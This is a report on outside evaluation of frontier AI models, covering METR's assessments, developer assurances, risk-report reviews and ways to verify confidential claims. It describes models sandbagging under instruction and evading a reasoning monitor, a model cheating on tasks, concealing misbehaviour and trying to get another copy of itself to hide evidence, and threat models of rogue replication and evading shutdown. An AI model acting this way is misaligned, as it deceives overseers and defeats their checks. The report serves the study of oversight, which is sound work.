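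Anthropic has doubts about its test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past the screening used by DNA-synthesis companies. The automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept designs that wouldn't. Anthropic plans to drop the test, but it has changed what counts as "high concern". In July 2026, a model reached that level if it evaded every screening method for at least one pathogen. In September, it had to meet all the grading criteria for all ten pathogens on every method. Anthropic doesn't point out the change in the September card. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen, and readers cannot tell whether it would have reached "high concern" under the July definition.

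To measure how well monitors catch sandbagging, OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A report of "no sandbagging detected" would therefore be much weaker evidence for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

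Most of these checks depend on someone reading transcripts. There are often too many for people to read, so evaluators use AI models to search them for cheating or refusals. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing the AI's findings with human judgements on a sample. It also recommends keeping full logs and recording each change to the set-up, the reason for it and its effect on the score. Its guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows it could still draw the wrong conclusion from a well-run test.

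### What to publish and what to withhold

The main argument for publishing more is that outsiders can find mistakes the developer missed. Company staff often test models under intense time pressure, and a benchmark that looks sound to them may have a flaw that a virologist would notice immediately. Publication also lets other evaluators reuse good methods.

McCaslin and colleagues add a warning from other industries. The drug company Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. A reporting standard makes omissions easier to see, but it offers only partial protection, because a company willing to hide results can also fill in a template dishonestly.

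But some details could help an attacker. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian member of the same international network wrote, recommends openness by default and describes three kinds of material to withhold:

- **Dangerous test content**, such as questions and answers about making weapons. Evaluators can instead explain how they built and checked the test, and perhaps show invented examples.
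- **Methods for getting past safeguards**, which would give attackers a set of instructions. The developer still needs the details so that it can fix the weakness.
- **Test questions that could end up in training data.** Evaluators can publish some and keep the rest private. If a model does much better on the published questions, it has probably seen them.

Withholding only a few questions may not be enough, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar practice questions for its next model. The guidance concludes that evaluators would have to withhold a large share of the test to reduce contamination substantially, but experts still disagree about how large that share must be.

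The AAIMES Network would also vary the detail by audience. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes could receive sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer could receive the full findings.

Security concerns cannot explain most of the gaps in published reports. A confidence interval, a checkpoint identifier or how long experts had for a test would not help anyone build a weapon. Developers could publish all of these with little effort, since they already have the information or can get it from the organisation that designed the test.

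Sample questions and elicitation methods are harder to publish safely. A developer can remove the name of the pathogen and the key steps from a sample question and still show the test's length, format and difficulty. Some elicitation methods would be useless to readers without their sensitive parts. For these, STREAM gives a developer credit if it shares the details with an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints a statement from that body in the model report. Readers then have to rely on the body's judgement, so they need to know what it saw, how long it had and whether it was free to criticise.

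## Private assurances and outside review of developers' risk reports

Developers answer some of an evaluator's questions privately and never publish the answers in a model report. These answers can matter as much as the test. For example, if a developer falsely assures an evaluator that training did not suppress a dangerous ability, the evaluator could mistake a low score for inability, no matter how carefully it ran the test.

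METR began asking for assurances systematically in August 2025, when it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements and monitoring of the model were not misleading. METR used the checklist again three months later for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published enough detail to show what each answer contributed.

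### The argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR assessed whether OpenAI's models might soon make AI researchers more than ten times faster or become capable of what METR calls rogue replication, in which a model acquires resources, keeps them and evades shutdown without human help. METR measured the model's ability, checked whether the result fitted the trend from earlier models, projected that trend about six months ahead, and compared the projected ability with what each danger would require.

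On METR's software tasks, the model had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at a 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the new model's time horizon was about 30 minutes.

METR then looked for reasons why 2 hours 42 minutes might be too low. Leaving out seven apparently broken tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and also counting cheating as success raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. OpenAI's own Codex harness did worse than METR's, with a time horizon of less than an hour, although METR couldn't run the two on exactly the same tasks. None of these results would have changed METR's conclusion.

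METR could not check everything this way, so it listed five assumptions and asked OpenAI about each. The first two columns below condense METR's list, and the third adds what could go wrong.

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI told METR | Possible effect if untrue |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or mislead METR | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | A low score could reflect suppression, and clean reasoning traces would mean little |
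| The model was not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | METR's measurements fitted the trend expected from the increase in effective training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning traces were harder to monitor than METR would assume | The model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI's staff could get much better performance than METR did |
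| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI didn't rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and gave it no security-critical functions without some human oversight | The model could have influenced the evidence about itself |
| METR's assumptions behind its upper limit for future models were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | The projection could start too low or rise too slowly |

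METR did not verify these statements and assumed they were true for the purposes of its assessment. Its conclusion is therefore conditional on them.

Two of the statements are worded narrowly enough that they could be honest and still mislead the evaluator. OpenAI said that it had shared techniques known to improve performance "drastically", so it could have withheld one that improved performance moderately. It denied "direct" training pressure on the reasoning traces, which does not rule out indirect effects from rewarding answers.

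OpenAI's answers and METR's checks also depended on each other. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, using an AI monitor on some and reading others by hand. The monitor flagged seven for signs of sandbagging, and reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The monitor was reasonably sensitive, having caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. But the model's written reasoning is good evidence only if OpenAI hadn't trained it to leave out thoughts about sandbagging, and METR had only OpenAI's assurance that it hadn't.

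Assurances also have to arrive in time. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4 and sent the checklist the next day. OpenAI answered the most critical parts on November 10. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint it had just declared final, and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR did so and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. Without the warning, METR might have published figures from a faulty set-up, and the scores might not have revealed the fault.

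### From a measurement to a forecast

The November measurement covered one model, but METR also wanted to cover models OpenAI might build by April 2026. It repeatedly resampled its data, and each sample gave a slightly different time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a different growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR moved the starting point of its projections back 60 days because OpenAI might have used an equally capable model internally before the release. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date, which gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for April.

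A simpler calculation gives a rough range. Six months plus the 60-day shift is about eight months of growth. In that time, a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes grows to about 6 hours if it doubles every seven months, the slower of two trends METR had described, or to 10 hours 48 minutes if it doubles every four months. METR's limit is higher because it also allows for an underestimated starting point and faster growth.

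METR thought most variations on its method would give an upper limit below 20 hours. It had chosen the 60-day shift before OpenAI told it anything on the subject, and later received confidential information that made it more confident in the 20-hour limit. Readers can follow the 13-hour calculation, but they have to trust METR's judgement of the confidential information.

Even 20 hours seemed too little for either danger. To make a researcher ten times faster, an AI system has to reduce 100 hours of work to 10. If the researcher still spends 15 hours reading and correcting the system's code, the work can go at most about 6.7 times faster. METR expected checking to take more than a tenth of the original time in at least some areas. It also expected models to do worse in real work than on its tasks, as earlier models had. Rogue replication would require a model to operate reliably for a long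 time while people tried to stop it.

METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, and that the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's models over the next six months was very low if the trend held. It could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute. It also left out the risk that models might sabotage work inside AI companies.

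Later measurements fit the forecast, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On the new set, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes. If the April limit rises in the same proportion as that model's time horizon, it becomes almost 20 hours. METR measured about 6.5 hours for both GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026. For GPT-5.4, it estimated about 6 hours without the cheated successes and 13 with them. All of these measurements are below the April limit, even without the adjustment.

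This is good evidence for METR's trend but weak evidence for OpenAI's assurances. If OpenAI had withheld a technique that doubled a model's performance, METR would probably have missed it in the later tests too. The later figures also come from released models, so they show little about what OpenAI was using internally in April.

### How much a doubtful assurance weakens a result

The invented example used earlier can also show the effect of an unreliable assurance. Of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous, and the 800 harmless ones always score low. With good elicitation, the test misses 20 dangerous models, so a model that scores low has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. With poor elicitation, the test misses 100 dangerous models.

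Now suppose the evaluator has only the developer's assurance that elicitation was good, and there is a 10% chance the assurance is false. The expected number of missed models is (0.9 × 20) + (0.1 × 100), or 28. The chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous is then 28 ÷ 828, or about 3.4%. That chance rises to about 7% if the assurance has a 50% chance of being false, and to about 11% if it is certainly false. A fairly reliable assurance therefore keeps most of the value of a good test. Whether 3.4% is low enough depends on how bad the danger is.

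Only assurances about dangerous models affect this figure, because a harmless model scores low whether the elicitation is good or poor. An evaluator should therefore ask how often an assurance would be false if the model were dangerous. That rate could be higher than the developer's overall rate of false assurances, since a dangerous result is the one most likely to delay a release. Suppose a developer's assurances are false for 5% of harmless models and 30% of dangerous ones. Across all 1,000 models, 10% of the assurances are false, but the chance that a model with a low score is dangerous is 5.2%, not the 3.4% that the overall rate would imply.

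A conclusion becomes less certain as it depends on more assurances. If it needs five independent statements to be true, and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%.

An evaluator can reduce doubt about a developer's answer by asking for the data behind it, such as the benchmark scores that METR received for Mythos 5.1, and comparing that data with its own results. Once a model is public, other people can also rerun public benchmarks and catch a false figure, which gives the developer a reason to be accurate. Outsiders cannot check statements about how the developer trained the model in this way.

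### When the test gives no usable figure

OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max supported a measurement that METR already had. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR relied partly on information from OpenAI instead of the measurement, because its time-horizon estimate ranged from about 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how it treated cheating.

Cheating had been a much smaller problem the previous November, when METR confirmed it in 14 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimate by only about an hour. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had previously tested with that harness, and counting the cheating runs as successes multiplied the estimate by more than 20. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

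METR therefore relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model had not reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

The trend alone could not have shown whether GPT-5.6 Sol departed from it, so errors in OpenAI's scores could affect METR's conclusion. Undetected cheating on OpenAI's tests would strengthen that conclusion, because the model's real ability would be lower than its scores. Poor elicitation or sandbagging would weaken it, since the scores would then understate what the model can do.

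OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the study. Reusing the questions saves time when a release is close and makes it easier to see what has changed. But an answer that was true in March may be out of date by June, so the developer needs to confirm the unchanged answers as well as supply new ones.

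Some of the information concerned GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour inside OpenAI, where the model had cheated, concealed misbehaviour and tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its reasoning traces, which reduced the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

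A weakness of this argument, which METR partly acknowledges, is that OpenAI can report only the incidents it catches. Ten reported incidents could be ten out of twelve or ten out of a hundred, and the ones it misses are probably better hidden. METR said it could become more concerned if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade the monitors. It thought an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not settle this, since an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now includes advice on analysing a developer's internal incidents and on assessing whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

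### Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026, METR (2026) examined two claims about Claude Opus 5.5. The first was that using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. The second was that AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing the model. Testing Opus 5.5 can help assess the first claim but is of little use for the second, which concerns several months of work inside the company, much of it with earlier models.

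METR had API access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments and the model-training contest it also used for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

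In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic reported that the model was at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 in AI research. Anthropic judged that the model was far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and the company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination".

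METR's test results could be consistent with Anthropic's statement about the doubling without being much evidence for it. If a model makes poor choices in an open-ended research task, AI may have made the company's research 1.5 times faster. But the research could also be 2.1 times faster, because staff can use the model for coding and make the research choices themselves. Checking Anthropic's statement requires its internal measures and an account of how the company interpreted them.

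### Reviewing an argument instead of a model

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. As tests become less decisive, judgments about a model's risk depend more on the developer's written case. METR has therefore begun reviewing these cases in addition to testing models.

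Testing produces new evidence and can reveal an ability that the developer missed. In a review, an outsider checks whether the developer's evidence supports the conclusion. Reviewers can find flaws that running the model would not reveal, such as a missing step in the argument or a badly worded survey question. They can also consider evidence that a test cannot produce, such as how staff use the model. But unless they collect evidence of their own, their judgement is only as reliable as the material the developer gives them.

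METR graded each main claim in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. The last grade is separate because a developer can reach a true conclusion through a poor argument. METR called a problem "significant" if it added meaningful uncertainty without changing the main conclusion, and "critical" if it would probably change that conclusion.

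### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research in any field. Anthropic argued that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields, and that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

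The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and harness. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that replacement was unlikely, although 40% is far from "very low".

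Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk can still bias the result, because people who understated the risk by mistake get no chance to correct their answers.

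The wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Anthropic told the employees that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a stricter safety level in its policy. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that employees could judge these matters accurately, because its experiments with software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

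The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all of them had answered "unlikely" from the start, up to about 17% of the company's researchers could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. METR treated the sample size as a minor problem compared with the answer options.

METR found two further gaps in the argument. Anthropic had not shown that AI research would become automated before dangerous research in other fields, such as biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an explicit argument, perhaps with comparisons between models and experts in each field. Anthropic had also considered only full automation, but research could still accelerate enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people chose only the overall direction.

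METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own measurements and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic, and the evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A reader told only that METR agreed with the conclusion would not learn either fact.

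### What METR saw and what Anthropic changed

METR started the review on March 6, 2026, when Anthropic gave it a confidential supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring of its own research pace, the survey questions, and details of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic later sent information on how staff used the model, results on a combined capability index, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this material meaningfully supported a lower estimate of the risk, but it still needed evidence from outside Anthropic to call the risk very low.

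The confidential material also revealed an error that readers of the public report could not have discovered. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but it told METR in correspondence that one of the five people it had contacted never directly answered the question. METR therefore objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

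METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. On April 27 it delivered two versions, an original review of the existing report and an updated review that assumed Anthropic would make the expected corrections. The updated review drops the objection about the missing answer and one minor point. It keeps the objections to the survey's design and to the gaps in the argument, because correcting the text could not resolve them. METR recommends the original review to readers, since it covers the report as METR first received it.

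For future surveys, METR asked for more participants, neutral wording and a description of how much each person had used the model. It also wanted the survey to offer an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or to let people give any percentage. It suggested that Anthropic publish other measures that could give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on different inputs to AI research. Respondents' hopes and habits would influence these measures less than they influence survey answers.

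### The review of the sabotage report

Anthropic had published a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage work or otherwise cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. METR saw a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had received similar material for a pilot report in 2025, along with sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests and the internal evidence that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

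Sample data is especially useful to a reviewer, who can check the developer's summary against individual test results. With only the summary, the reviewer has to assume that Anthropic classified each case correctly.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Its main disagreement was about how much Anthropic's alignment assessment could detect. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so similar misbehaviour could also have gone unnoticed. METR asked for deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model might disguise.

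METR reviewed both the original February 11 version and the March 3 revision, and again recommended its review of the original. As with automated research, it would have been less confident without evidence from public use, in this case several weeks without a major incident. Both reviews relied partly on evidence that was available only after release. A reviewer working before release would have to find other evidence or accept more uncertainty.

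### A private estimate close to the threshold

METR had much more to work with when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's next report, published in August 2026. It read a private version and could compare it with data from its own study of research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says the study took 11 weeks and covered data on unreleased models, computing and staffing, staff surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only the report itself when they reviewed its section on misalignment.

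Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version than in the public one about how much AI had accelerated its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

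The public wording was accurate about the central estimate, but readers could not tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, and also concludes that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

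METR's own study is also too uncertain for either METR or Anthropic to establish whether AI has sped up progress by more or less than a factor of 2. According to Lorica, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, giving a factor of about 1.8, which would fit Anthropic's statement in September that AI had not caused a sustained doubling. But the overall estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

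## Protecting and checking confidential information

METR could compare Anthropic's private estimate with its public wording only because Anthropic had agreed to show METR both. Developers share such material on condition that most of it stays secret, so readers have to trust an evaluator's account of evidence they cannot see.

### What developers could lose

A developer's training methods are valuable to its competitors. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor who learned a year's worth of a leading developer's improvements could match its models with about 35% of the computation it would otherwise need. Even limited access can expose a model's design. Log-probabilities save evaluators many queries, but researchers have also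 used them to work out the width of a commercial model's internal layers.

Training data is expensive to assemble and may contain personal information that privacy law prevents a developer from sharing. Secrecy can also protect a developer from copyright claims, but outsiders have less reason to accept secrecy for that purpose.

Other details would help attackers, since someone who knows how a filter works can design requests to get past it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives misuse and commercial sensitivity as the reasons the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. METR accepts much of this and considers it very reasonable for developers to check outside reports for trade secrets.

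Sharing information also takes staff time. Someone has to find the records, decide what the evaluator may see, explain it and check the evaluator's draft. In METR's pilot study of four companies in early 2026, company staff put substantial effort into a process that had no template.

Each evaluator also gives attackers another place to look for secrets. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, identify seven security risks of outside access, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the test ends. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google.

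METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

METR (2026) described its precautions in February. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see the model's answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. New staff practise answering awkward questions, because denying that METR has one model can reveal by elimination which model it does have. Staff are also not supposed to use private knowledge when they comment on developers, so the public learns what METR has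 seen mainly through its official reports.

### What evaluators need to keep from developers

If a developer sees an evaluator's test questions, the questions may end up in the training data of its next model. If the developer knows the scoring rule, it can raise the score without changing the ability the test is meant to measure. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emissions controls the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when its model is being tested.

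Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict with sets. Let *P*ₘ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*ₑ what the evaluator requires. A privacy problem exists if these overlap (*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅). The problem is mutual if the evaluator's private information also overlaps with the owner's requirements (*P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅). For example, an evaluator may need details of the training data that the owner wants to protect. The owner may want to watch the test to check that the evaluator keeps to the agreed rules, but would then see the questions, which the evaluator wants to keep private.

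Most outside tests run on the developer's servers, where the developer could record every question. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain their data. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues did not know whether evaluators received this promise or whether anyone could verify it. For this reason, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back its fully private set.

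Too much secrecy can make a test worse. After METR evaluated an Anthropic model in 2023, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of this benefit from deeper access and more information, although they might spend time rediscovering things the developer already knew. An evaluator can also discuss its harness and practice tasks with the developer without sharing the final questions in advance.

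### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

METR worked under three different sets of terms in 2026.

| Exercise | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Redact or anonymise its own information, or withdraw silently before approving any of it for publication | Its own conclusions, with a note where it considered redactions highly relevant |
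| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Review and approve METR's post, and legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | Anything that depended only on information that was now public |
| Study of Anthropic's research and review of its risk report, August to October | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether the findings depended significantly on it |

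OpenAI had the most formal control, but METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone after the review. Such an understanding offers little protection if the findings are alarming and the company wants to suppress them. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Even a minor redaction can remove useful information. Lucas Sato of METR listed what the organization had left out of its 2025 report on GPT-5: details and exact wording of the assurance checklist, longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions. Still, a reader would need the checklist's exact wording to notice an assurance that was true but too narrow.

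In the four-company pilot, no company could veto the public report. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which of its information METR could disclose. METR then sent all four companies a draft of the public report as notice a week before publication.

The companies' right to withdraw silently was a serious weakness. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers would not have known if a fifth had left because its private results looked bad.

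METR also wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies. It contested redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts free use of models and needs companies' cooperation to study unreleased models or internal records. Anthropic's conditions for independence, which include not depending on the company financially or operationally, are therefore hard to meet in full.

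Redactions were easier to see in the August to October exercise than in the pilot because the terms let METR disclose them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. In the pilot, METR had removed several interesting supporting details without a note, but it could state that, apart from the exceptions it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The redactions mattered more in the later exercise because they covered most of the key evidence. METR had the same right to disclose redactions in its review of Anthropic's August risk report, where it described all the important ones.

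A report with no redactions can still depend on private evidence. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) discussed the passages Anthropic had removed. Anthropic's February report on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied on evidence the public could not see, such as the full staff survey. METR did not assess whether omitting this evidence was appropriate (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

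Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop from opaque judgements. Auditors can verify a claim when there is an agreed way to test it, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. METR's study of Anthropic supports this argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Other experts, who might have interpreted it differently, could not see it.

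The strongest argument against publishing the methods behind rapid AI research is that, if such research is dangerous, publication could worsen the danger by helping other developers speed up too. A developer could still get a second opinion without publishing the methods by giving the same evidence to two evaluators and having each write its conclusions before seeing the other's.

### Ways to check a private claim

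**Reading rooms.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. They see original records, so they don't have to rely on a summary, but they take away only their conclusions. They still cannot be sure that the company showed them every relevant record.

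For its 11-week study, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". If this access lets METR search internal records itself, METR can find documents that nobody at the company thought to provide. But such access exposes a great deal of confidential information, and few evaluators can spare people for months at one company.

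Staff interviews, like the 15 or so that METR held at Anthropic, can reveal disagreements among staff, or practices that differ from the written policy. They work best for facts that many people know. If one in five researchers knows of a problem and would mention it if asked, 15 interviews with randomly chosen researchers would have about a 96% chance of uncovering it. If only one in 50 knows, the chance falls to about 26%. It could be lower still if the company chooses whom the evaluator meets, or if staff are afraid to speak openly.

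**Controlled queries of datasets.** An evaluator could query the developer's servers and receive only a limited answer, such as how often a passage appears in the training data. This would help the evaluator estimate contamination without seeing the rest of the data. But Bucknall and colleagues consider simple lookups inadequate for finding dangerous material, because the evaluator would have to know what to search for.

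An evaluator that searches the training data for its private test questions may also have to reveal them to the developer, who in one proposed system must read and approve the evaluator's code. The evaluator could instead send fingerprints (short codes computed from the text), but simple fingerprints match only exact copies and would miss a paraphrase. The answer also doesn't prove that the developer searched all its training data. Developers' commercial and legal concerns about their datasets are another obstacle.

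A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner see inside. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the evaluator supplies encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test and releases the score, along with a signed record of which program it ran. If the hardware is secure, neither party sees what the other supplied.

Running evaluations inside an enclave could solve the mutual privacy problem for simple tests. But an early demonstration handled only benchmarks, and the model's architecture had to be revealed to the evaluator. Many dangerous-capability evaluations also need tools, long runs and people to read the transcripts, all of which are harder to fit into an enclave.

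**Cryptographic proofs** could show which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which the developer first makes a commitment, which works like a sealed fingerprint of the model. The developer then produces a proof for each response that the committed model generated it. The proof is a zkSNARK, which is designed to be quick to check and to keep the model's weights secret.

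If a developer makes a cryptographic commitment to the checkpoint it gives evaluators and later releases a stronger model under the same name, it cannot produce proofs for the new model that match the commitment. A harmless update would also break the match, so a mismatch shows only that the model changed. The proofs don't show how the developer trained the model or whether the model was sandbagging.

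Cost is the main obstacle to routine use of provable inference. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for Anthropic's prototype. If the price rose in proportion, one of AISI's $10 attempts at a cyber task would cost between $700 and $950.

Evaluators could save money by asking for proofs of only some responses, as long as the developer cannot tell in advance which ones. If the developer had used a different model for 10% of the responses, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If the test had 3,000 responses, proofs for those 30 would roughly double its cost.

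A neutral intermediary could see both sides' confidential information and tell each side only what it needs to know. This would require no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

Developers could also give every model version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest. This would prevent accidental confusion, such as that between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that gave different results on the same cyber range, though it cannot stop a dishonest developer from mislabelling a model.

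### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far an audit's conclusions depend on trusting what the company says. Charnock and colleagues' access levels instead describe what the evaluator receives. Some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier AI models.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered this the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company.

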